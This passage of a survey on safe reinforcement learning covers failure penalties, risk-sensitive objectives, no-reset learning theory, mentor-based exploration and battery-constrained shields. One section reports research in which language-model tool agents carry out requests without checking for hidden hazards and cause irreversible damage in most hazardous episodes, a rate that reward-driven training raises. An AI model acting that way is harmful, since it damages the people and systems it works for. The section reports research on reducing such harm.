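Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that loses a point per unit of time on a shelf and gains one while falling off it. If the fall lasts one time unit, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 to keep the robot on the shelf. By the same formula, a fall of five units requires a penalty above about 295. They conclude that designers should penalise the earliest sign of an inevitable failure.

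The required penalty also depends on how the designer describes the task, and rewards that look like harmless hints can raise it. In a simulated satellite problem with a discount factor of 0.6, failure meant crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward only for reaching its target orbit and stopping there, any failure penalty above zero was enough. Adding a reward of 1 for being near the right height at any speed raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite could earn that reward while heading for failure. Deducting reward for high speed instead raised it to 136.

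### Why the theorem rarely turns into a guarantee

Massiani and colleagues could find those two numbers because their satellite had only two state variables, so they could solve the problem by brute force on a grid. For most systems, nobody knows the quantities the formula needs, such as the longest time from a doomed state to failure and the return of the worst viable state. Working these out requires knowing which states are doomed, which is already most of the safety problem. Sometimes a usable bound exists. For the car, the time to brake to a standstill limits how far ahead a collision can become unavoidable.

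Massiani and colleagues warn that choosing an enormous penalty to avoid the calculation may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. In Thomas and colleagues' simulations of walking and running robots, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. Their algorithm estimates the necessary penalty from the rewards observed so far and an assumed horizon of ten steps. It had far fewer violations than the safe-learning methods they compared it with, but it still had some.

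The theorem also applies only to policies that are exactly optimal. In the proof, lowering the value of a doomed state does not affect viable states. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so a large penalty on one side of the boundary between doomed and viable states distorts the value estimates on the other. Massiani and colleagues call it "an important open question" whether a finite penalty guarantees safety for neural network policies. The failures of PPO with a simple penalty on the harder CRAX tasks do not contradict the theorem, since there was no guarantee that the penalty was large enough or that training found the optimum.

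Finally, the proof relies on the system being deterministic. An action that leads to a doomed state is then certain to incur the full penalty, so a large enough penalty outweighs any benefit. In a random system, the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of failure, so the smaller that chance, the larger the penalty has to be. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy systems if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure regardless of the noise.

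Such states may be of little use, however. Suppose the whole cliff grid is slippery, and the agent slides one square south on 0.1% of steps. Every route to the goal now carries some risk, although the route along the second row leads to only about one fall in 100,000 trips. The agent can avoid all risk only by staying in the left-hand column forever, and this becomes the optimal policy if rewards are discounted and the penalty is large enough.

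Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random systems with a weaker goal, which is to choose actions whose risk of eventual failure can be kept below some level p. Their argument requires a clear gap between safe and dangerous actions. Dangerous actions must lead to failure soon, with a probability that exceeds p even after discounting. They did not test the extension.

### Tolerating a little risk

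Since some risk is often unavoidable, a designer may want to allow a small amount of it. Massiani and colleagues use a simple example to show that penalties cannot do this reliably. An agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the risk limit allows the dangerous action at most 10% of the time. The best policy within the limit takes it exactly 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the dangerous action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so every probability from 0 to 100% is optimal and the agent has no reason to choose 10%.

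This fits with what Skalse and Abate found. A reward function can often encode a ban on failure, at least for the optimal policy, but it usually can't encode a limit on average risk, so researchers use constrained MDPs for such limits.

### Learning that rewards randomness

Popular algorithms such as soft actor-critic add a bonus for randomness to the return, mainly to encourage exploration. The bonus is a *temperature* α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) extends the penalty theorem to this *entropy-regularised* learning, but the result is weaker.

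The optimal policy here chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the value of the action, including future bonuses, and α is the temperature. This probability is never zero, so the agent sometimes takes unsafe actions however large the penalty. If an unsafe action is worth 10 points less than a safe one, it is about 0.00005 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but 0.14 times as likely at a temperature of 5. The theorem guarantees only that, for any small number δ, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action in a viable state at or below δ. That limit applies to each step separately, so the risk can still add up over a long run. The penalty also has to grow with the temperature.

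The designer can restore strict safety by always using the trained policy's most likely action instead of sampling. The resulting policy is safe if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold and the theorem's assumptions hold. These assumptions again include deterministic dynamics and an exact optimum.

Randomness also has a benefit. Fewer actions are safe next to a cliff, so an agent that earns a bonus for keeping many actions available tends to stay further away. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances to their actions. But the hopping robot performed worse, moving more slowly and sometimes, at high temperatures, learning to stand still.

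### Objectives that give more weight to bad outcomes

Instead of changing the penalty, a designer can replace the average. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, lists the usual alternatives, which all use the distribution of the return G:

- *Value at risk* at level τ is the return at the boundary of the worst share τ of runs.
- *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return within that worst share.
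- *Entropic risk* is −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λG)]. The exponential makes very low returns count far more than slightly low ones. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

Farhi proposes maximising the probability that the return reaches a required level ρ. The table compares the objectives on the original slippery edge, with the penalty kept at 100.

| Objective | Edge path | Row above | Preferred path |
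|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −14.1 | −15 | Edge |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | −13 | −15 | Edge |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −34.4 | −15 | Row above |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.02 | −16.9 | −15 | Row above |
| Probability of a return of at least −20 | 99% | 100% | Row above |
| Probability of a return of at least −14 | 99% | 0% | Edge |

Value at risk misses the danger because falls happen on only 1% of trips, so the trip at the boundary of the worst 5% is an ordinary one. CVaR weights each fall 20 times as heavily as the plain average does, which is enough to change the choice. But if the edge were a hundred times less slippery, an agent using either CVaR or entropic risk at these settings would choose the edge again. Both measures make the agent more cautious, but neither limits how often it falls.

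Farhi's objective includes in the state the return still needed to reach the required level, which avoids a conflict with the proof that no Markovian reward can express risk aversion. Because the agent then knows how much it has already earned, a reward of 1 for reaching that level is enough. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning can solve this enlarged problem.

Farhi tests the idea on routing through a network with random travel times, where the aim is to arrive within a time budget. At one junction, the best move is down if less than about 17 units of time remain and right otherwise. In another example, raising the budget from 80 to 90 units increases the best achievable probability of arriving on time from 0.36 to 0.84. Plotting this probability against the budget shows a designer how much more time a given gain in reliability requires.

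However, the general formula's recursion multiplies the probability by the discount factor γ at every step, so it calculates the stated probability only when γ is 1. Farhi uses 0.99 in the experiments, so an extra step lowers a route's score by 1% even if the chance of arriving on time is the same.

How well the objective works as a safety measure depends heavily on the required return. The last two rows of the table differ only in that return but lead to opposite choices. The objective also does not measure how badly a run fails. Once the required return is out of reach, every action scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer arriving late to crashing.

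### Tail-aware training of language-model agents

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, tested this approach on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 tasks from 64 areas of business. Every request is harmless, but in about 12% of episodes a hidden hazard makes carrying it out directly likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can check first, which slightly reduces its reward. Acting without checking yields more reward on average, so the agent faces much the same choice as on the slippery edge.

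The usual training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes attempts with positive scores more likely. The new method, tail-aware post-training or TAP, passes these scores z through an exponential borrowed from entropic risk. In a group of n attempts:

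wᵢ = e^(−2zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−2zⱼ),  new score = 1 − n wᵢ

Suppose a group of eight contains five attempts that act directly and succeed, two that check first and one that causes harm. With made-up rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1, the scores are as follows:

| Attempt | GRPO | GRPO, penalty × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly and succeeds | +0.42 | +0.39 | +0.98 |
| Checks first | +0.27 | +0.35 | +0.98 |
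| Causes harm | −2.64 | −2.65 | −6.87 |

GRPO gives over 50% more credit to acting directly than to checking, whereas TAP gives them almost equal credit and concentrates on the harmful attempt. Multiplying the penalty by eight hardly changes the harmful attempt's score under GRPO, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty.

Dong and colleagues trained three small open models on SafeTask and on an adapted version of another benchmark, CAPE-Bench. They also tried a version of GRPO with a constraint on harm. The table shows, for episodes with a hazard, the percentage in which the agent caused harm.

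| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with constraint | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

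GRPO made every model more dangerous, as we would expect if the reward favours acting directly. TAP made every model safer without making it do less. In episodes without a hazard, TAP-trained models completed between 94% and 99% of SafeTask tasks. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B learned to ask for permission almost every time.

Multiplying the penalties by eight left GRPO's harm rate on SafeTask between 94% and 96%. This result is weak evidence against penalties in general, because GRPO's rescaling cancels most of the increase. The finite-penalty theorem applies to agents that maximise the actual return, which GRPO does not quite do.

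TAP departs from its own theory in a similar way, because it rescales the rewards first and so does not maximise the entropic risk of the real rewards. When Dong and colleagues left out the rescaling, harm on SafeTask rose to 72% for Qwen3-8B, 91% for OLMo-3-7B and almost 100% for Gemma-3-4B. They explain that attempts become more alike as training goes on, so the differences in reward shrink and the exponential loses its effect.

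Even with TAP, the three models caused harm in more than half of the SafeTask episodes that contained a hazard. When Qwen3-8B runs the same request 16 times, the chance of at least one harmful run is 60% with TAP and 87% with GRPO. TAP has no proven limit on how often harm occurs in either case.

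## Proofs about learning by trial and error

An agent can calculate which actions lead to failure if it knows its environment. Otherwise it has to learn which ones do, and most theorems about how well it can learn this assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

### Environments where every mistake can be undone

Theorists usually measure learning by *regret*, the reward an agent misses out on while it learns. If ρ\* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can earn, the regret after T steps is

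Regret(T) = (ρ\* − r₁) + (ρ\* − r₂) + … + (ρ\* − r_T)

An algorithm counts as successful if its average regret, Regret(T)/T, falls to zero as T grows. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, point out that if nothing resets the environment, proving this requires an extra assumption about the environment's structure. The usual assumption is that some policy leads from any state to any other. Researchers call such an environment "communicating" or "ergodic". It is recoverable because it has no traps, meaning states the agent can never get back from.

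How fast an agent can learn then depends on the *diameter* D, the expected time the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states furthest apart. With S states and A actions, worst-case regret after T steps grows at least in proportion to √(DSAT), and the best algorithms come close to this rate. Ignoring constant factors, an environment with 50 states, four actions and a diameter of 20 gives a regret of about 63,000 after a million steps and 630,000 after 100 million, so the average per step falls from 0.063 to 0.0063. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, and a guarantee that depends on D then no longer limits the regret.

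The cliff-walking grid has no traps because a fall only sends the agent back to the start. The Q-learning agent can therefore fall hundreds of times and still find the shortest path. If the first fall destroyed the agent, it would learn nothing more.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment recoverable if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They object that other researchers present recoverability as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems violate it. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover on its own after a crash. They propose limiting the agent to policies from which it could still return home with a chosen probability, but calculating that probability requires prior beliefs about how the environment works.

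Without any such knowledge, no learner is guaranteed to do well, even in a tiny environment. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses one with three states: a start state and two end states the agent can never leave. Suppose one end state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, and the agent has no information about which of its two actions leads where. If it picks the first action with probability q, it ends up in the wrong state with probability 1 − q in one version of the environment and q in the other. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in that version the agent loses at least half of the available reward on average, however long it continues.

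Theorists have two common ways to avoid this problem without assuming that the environment is recoverable. They can reset the agent after each episode, so that a crash affects at most the rest of that episode. This is possible in a simulator but not with a hospital patient. Alternatively, they can compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Zamir and colleagues call this γ-regret and note that an agent can achieve a low average γ-regret in any finite environment. But a crashed drone gets no reward whatever it does, so its γ-regret is zero from then on.

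### Why a falling average risk is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure survival directly. They use μₜ for the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability that it gets through T steps is then

P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The first section's constant risk of 0.1% per step thus leaves about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Learning should reduce the risk over time, but the chance of survival depends on how quickly the risk falls. The table compares a constant risk with two that start at 1% and decline.

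| Risk at step t | Average risk over 10,000 steps | Chance of surviving 10,000 steps | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 99) | 0.046% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 9)² | 0.001% | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the second row gets steadily safer, and its average risk falls to zero, just as a successful learner's average regret does. Yet it is almost certain to be destroyed within 10,000 steps. For an agent to have any chance of surviving forever, the *sum* of all its risks must be finite. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk from learning, not just the average, to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

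The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy requires the agent to try each action infinitely often. If the agent tries an action at random with a probability that declines over time, it will meet this requirement only if those probabilities add up to infinity. But if the action has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, an infinite sum means the agent is certain to be destroyed.

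### Why an agent that can learn anything must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that exploring only where it seems worthwhile does not keep an agent safe if the agent must be able to learn the best behaviour in every possible environment.

The proofs cover any environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones that change over time or depend on the agent's entire history. The environment never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the *value* of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average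 over time shrinks to zero.

This standard is low in one respect. The best possible value is always calculated from the agent's present position, so an agent in a trap meets the standard once it does as well as possible there. Yet meeting even this standard is enough to put the agent in danger.

The proof assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. The agent may occasionally receive the maximum reward, but not almost all the time.

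Suppose an agent controls a warehouse robot that keeps passing the top of a staircase. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the robot drives down the stairs only a limited number of times, say three, and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the robot drives down the stairs a fourth time. After that, it receives the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so the agent must learn to do well in it too.
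3. The robot never makes the fourth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and cannot tell them apart.
4. In the second environment, the robot could achieve a value of 1 every time it passes the stairs. Its actual value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap therefore never shrinks to zero, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

The robot must therefore drive down the stairs infinitely often. However many bad falls it has had, there is always a possible environment in which the next one brings the reward. The same argument applies to any plan of finite length that a program could carry out, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

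If the robot has at least a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip down the stairs, its chance of surviving n trips is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. It can avoid eventual destruction only if opportunities for it to be destroyed stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this state "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world that can no longer reach any danger has probably lost most of its freedom to act. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The same holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that opportunities for destruction may continue if they become rare enough.

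"Incapacitated" is a harsh word for some of the cases it covers. The definition fits an agent in a padded room, but also one whose owners have put a gate across the stairs and removed every other hazard. The theorem applies to events in general, and destruction is one example. Any event, good or bad, that the agent keeps having a real chance to bring about will eventually happen.

### Which agents the theorem covers

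The theorem applies to agents that learn only from their actions and the results, never restart, and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Cohen and colleagues name three known asymptotically optimal designs: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. All three try everything even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

Cohen and colleagues have shown that designers cannot have both a guarantee that an agent will eventually learn the best behaviour in every computable environment and a guarantee that it will survive in a dangerous one. PPO and the other algorithms used in robotics lack the first guarantee, so the theorem does not imply that they will destroy their robots. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could run for centuries before its fatal experiment and still fit it.

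Simpler kinds of exploration can still destroy an ordinary agent. If falls were fatal, the epsilon-greedy cliff walker on the edge path would have about a 0.6% chance of surviving 20 crossings.

The theorem does not apply to an agent trained in a simulator that resets after every crash, since destruction there only ends an episode. It also does not apply to an agent whose designers have built in the knowledge that driving down stairs never brings a reward, because that agent can rule out the second environment in the proof.

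Some agents avoid the risks of exploration because they stop exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a probability for every computable environment and maximises expected reward, may eventually decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always earns 0.5. The second earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that this date will never come. At the outset, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for sticking with the first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is now worth at most 0.455, so the agent sticks with the first action forever. If the date was step 1,000, the agent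 loses half the possible reward from then on.

An agent that stops exploring no longer has to try every action, but stopping doesn't make it safe. It may already have done something dangerous before it stopped, or the action it rates highest may be dangerous.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

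In an experiment, Mentee moved around a 10 × 10 grid where some cells dispensed rewards and others were traps, in which an agent lost 30 points at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outperformed its mentor, to which it handed control on only about 7% of steps.

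This test used one small environment and a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake. The theorem also does not guarantee that Mentee survives. Mentee is as safe as the mentor when it explores, but it may still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

Plaut and colleagues ask whether a mentor's help can guarantee that an agent survives. In their model, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent gets no other feedback, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely one was. Its regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus its own. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help should also fall to zero.

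The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that what is safe in one situation is nearly safe in similar ones. If the agent is in situation x but copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, its risk at that step differs from the risk of what the mentor would do in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

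Their first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor never does. As the number of steps grows, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1.

For example, let each situation be a random number between 0 and 1, set L to 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a separate coin toss decides which. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to 0.005% in the middle. The agent runs for a million steps and asks for help 1,000 times. Help in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000, it has to guess and is wrong about half the time, which makes roughly 450,000 wrong actions with an average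 risk of 0.0025% each. Its chance of survival is then about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, although no single action has a risk above 0.005%.

Longer runs require more sections in the construction, which makes the mentor's policy more complicated. The second theorem rules this out by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is *learnable* in a standard sense. One measure of learnability is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres" has a VC dimension of 1, because some rules brake at a given distance and others do not, but no rule brakes at the longer of two distances and not at the shorter. If the VC dimension is finite and the environment cannot concentrate on a few hand-picked situations, Plaut and colleagues'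 algorithm achieves both aims, because its total regret and its rate of asking for help approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. With a stricter measure of learnability, the condition on the environment is unnecessary.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not chosen in a sufficiently similar situation. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the risk of each mistake.

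The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so if the mentor would crash on 5% of runs, an agent with no regret may do so too. The guarantee also depends heavily on local generalisation. Without it, a single wrong action could be fatal even in a situation very similar to a familiar one, and Plaut and colleagues show that survival then cannot be guaranteed, even for learnable policies.

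### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

A robot that can safely stand still can easily avoid catastrophe, but it usually has a task to do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. The paper compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and then act independently. If the agent falls into a trap on the first step, the comparison therefore counts everything the mentor earns afterwards as the agent's loss, unlike under γ-regret.

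The proof treats any departure from where the mentor's actions would lead as a catastrophe. If R is a bound on the total extra risk of such a departure over T steps, the lost reward is at most (T + 1) × R, because after a departure the agent can lose at most one point at each remaining step. By the earlier result, R approaches zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too, even though some mistakes are permanent.

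The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the share over a run of T steps is roughly proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table applies this formula to a run of a million steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, the agent would need about 10²² steps before the share fell to 10%, because it has to collect advice in every region of the state space and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, which could considerably reduce the number of questions.

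The algorithm's designers acknowledge that it is not ready for practical use. It has to measure exactly how similar two states are, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. The algorithm assumes that advice about one state carries over to similar states, as a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray normally applies to one of 3.1 mm. But if the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that treats the two spots as almost the same violates this assumption, and the agent may not ask for help when it should.

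### Why "never" takes more than a finite amount of experience

An agent trained in a simulator can make fatal mistakes without harm, so it doesn't need a mentor to survive training. But there are still safety requirements it can't be guaranteed to learn to meet. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". One example is "never reach state q".

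They use two environments that differ only in what the actions do. The agent starts in state g, and each action usually leaves it there. With a small probability p, it moves to another state:

| Action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Moves to h with probability p | Moves to q with probability p |
| a₂ | Moves to q with probability p | Moves to h with probability p |

State h is safe, and the agent stays there once it arrives. An agent that always takes a₁ will never enter q in the first environment but is certain to enter it eventually in the second. To choose correctly, it must have seen at least one move out of g during training. The chance of this in N tries is at most

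1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million, an agent that makes 10,000 tries has about a 1% chance of seeing such a move. The other 99% of the time, it has no evidence about which environment it is in and can only guess. So in at least one of the two environments, it ends up with the right policy no more than about 50.5% of the time.

More training helps for any given p. Yang and colleagues show that to find the right policy with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) tries. A 95% chance of success therefore takes at least 2.3 million tries if p is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p could be even smaller, no fixed number of tries is enough for every environment.

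Their general theorem covers every LTL requirement. An algorithm can be guaranteed to learn a nearly optimal policy from an amount of experience that does not depend on the unknown probabilities only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the requirement has been met. "Avoid q for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never enter q" and "eventually reach h" do not. The result holds even if the agent can reset the environment or try any action in any state any number of times. A simulator therefore does not solve the problem unless the designer can read the probabilities from its code.

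Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this pair of environments, with the goal "eventually reach h" and values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples an algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time. Someone who does not know p cannot tell from the number of samples whether training has lasted long enough.

The theorem does not contradict the many proofs that reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy from a limited number of samples. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) explains that those proofs usually concern discounted or time-limited rewards, where a small error in a probability causes only a small error in the return. Suppose the agent pays a penalty on entering q, the discount factor is 0.99 and p is one in a million. Always choosing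 the wrong action lowers the expected return by only about 0.01% of the penalty. Unless the penalty is very large, a policy that does this therefore counts as nearly optimal, even though it is certain to enter q eventually.

### How a time limit or a known minimum probability helps

If the agent will run for a limited time, an event too rare to show up in sufficiently long training is also too rare to matter much in use. Suppose the agent will run for 1,000 steps, and its designer accepts a 1% chance of entering q. An action is then acceptable if its risk is below one in 100,000 per step. If the agent tries the action 300,000 times in training without entering q, its designer can be 95% confident that the risk is below that level. The same arithmetic applies to testing a finished policy. But checking just one action in one state takes 300 times as many tries as the agent will take steps in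 use. An agent that will run for ten times as long needs ten times as many tries.

Suppose instead that the designer knows every possible move in the environment has a probability of at least one in 10,000. If the agent tries the action 30,000 times without entering q, the designer can be 95% confident that the action never leads there. This conclusion holds for unlimited time because the probability of entering q is either zero or at least one in 10,000. In physical systems, however, such a minimum is often hard to justify. A gust of wind strong enough to throw a drone into a wall may have a probability of one in 10,000 per flight, one in a million, or less.

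Perez and colleagues show that knowing the *recurrence time* is also enough. This is roughly how long a run must be to reveal the behaviour the agent will settle into forever. Given the recurrence time, their algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy for any LTL requirement, and the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the recurrence time and the size of the environment. A designer who knows only the minimum probability can calculate an upper limit for the recurrence time, but this limit can be far too high to use. For an environment with three states, a minimum probability of one in a million and a 5% margin of error, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. In Yang and colleagues' pair of environments, about three million steps would be enough.

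## Running out of battery, fuel or money

A drone that runs out of battery over a lake may have made its mistake hundreds of steps earlier, when it flew too far from the charger. Every move it made may have been ordinary, with no rule against it. When a drone hits a building, by contrast, the fault usually lies in its last few actions.

### The mistake comes long before the failure

Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, trained a PPO agent to fly a simulated drone over every part of a target area. Each step in the air uses one unit of charge, and the drone can recharge only after landing in a marked zone. The agent receives the battery level as part of its state. The researchers compared three rules for removing actions from its options:

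- The *valid* rule removes actions that make no sense, such as taking off while already in the air.
- The *immediate* rule also removes moves that lead straight into a no-fly zone.
- The *invariant* rule also removes moves after which the drone could no longer get back to a landing zone.

Only the invariant rule keeps the drone from running out of battery. It uses the number of steps the drone needs from each cell of the map to reach the nearest landing zone and land. A drone with 10 units left may enter a cell only if it could land within nine steps from there. The other two rules allow a drone with 10 units left to be ten moves from the nearest landing zone. That drone can no longer land in time, but it can make nine more moves before anything goes wrong.

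This delay also weakens a penalty for running out, because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 500 steps, the penalty has to be about 150 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one.

### Why a limit on average use is not enough

Suppose a drone has a battery of 8 units, and a trip uses either 4 or 10 units with equal probability, depending on the wind. The average trip uses 7 units, so the drone meets a limit of 8 on expected consumption, but it runs out of power on half of its trips. Recharging after each trip doesn't help, because the battery holds only 8 units and the 4 left over from an easy trip can't be saved for a hard one. The chance of completing ten trips in a row is about one in a thousand.

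In *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016), Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues call a limit on expected consumption a *soft* constraint, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular run stays within the limit. They treat energy as a *hard* constraint, which must hold in every run, because a robot with an empty battery can no longer act.

A limit on total consumption can also be too strict. A robot with an 8-unit battery may use 80 units in a day without any danger if it recharges in time. What matters is the level at each moment, so Brázdil and colleagues update it after every step:

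new level = min(old level + u, capacity)

Here u is negative when the robot uses energy and positive when it recharges. The energy level must stay above zero until the robot reaches its target. A constrained MDP limits an expected total, so it does not impose this requirement.

### Working out when to turn back

*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler model, in which each action uses a known amount of the resource and the agent can refill only in certain *reload states*, always to full capacity. If the agent always knows which state it is in, an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model can find a policy with which the agent never runs out and still achieves its goal.

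Each state has a threshold, the lowest resource level from which the agent can safely carry on. At a charger the threshold is zero, if a full battery is enough to continue from there. Elsewhere, the threshold depends on the worst result of each action. Suppose that moving east uses 2 units and normally takes a robot to a cell with a threshold of 3, but the robot occasionally slips into a cell with a threshold of 6. The robot therefore needs 8 units to move east safely, however rare the slip. If moving west uses 1 unit and always leads to a cell with a threshold of 5, the robot needs 6 units to go west. With 6 or 7 units it has to go west, and with 8 or more it can go either way.

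The strategies in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (2021) use such levels to switch between pursuing the mission and reloading. When the resource becomes too low to continue safely, the agent heads for a reload state, then resumes the mission.

### When the agent does not know where it is

A real robot often has only a rough idea of its position. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, extend the method to an agent that knows its battery level and whether it is at a charger, but not its exact state. They compute a shield as follows:

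1. List every state the agent could be in, given its past actions, its sensor readings and the charge it has used. A state stays on the list however unlikely it is.
2. Build a new model in which each state is one of these lists together with a guess about which entry is the true one. A list counts as a charger only if every entry on it is a charger.
3. Use the earlier algorithm to calculate thresholds in this model. A threshold is now the lowest level at which the agent can avoid running out and still have some chance of reaching its goal.
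4. Find the chargers from which, for at least one guess, the agent has no safe way to the goal even with a full battery. Stop counting them as chargers and calculate the thresholds again. Repeat this until no such chargers remain.
5. For each list and action, find the lowest battery level that is sufficient for every entry on the list and every possible result. The shield allows the action only at or above this level.

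If a vehicle may be in a cell where moving north requires 4 units or in one where it requires 7, the shield requires 7.

Step 4 corrects an error that the guesses introduce. In an example by Ajdarów and colleagues, the agent arrives at one of two places that look the same but require different actions. The wrong action leads to a charger with no route to the goal. A policy in the new model can use the guess to choose the right action, but the real agent doesn't have that information. After the wrong action, it could recharge forever without running out, but it would never finish its task.

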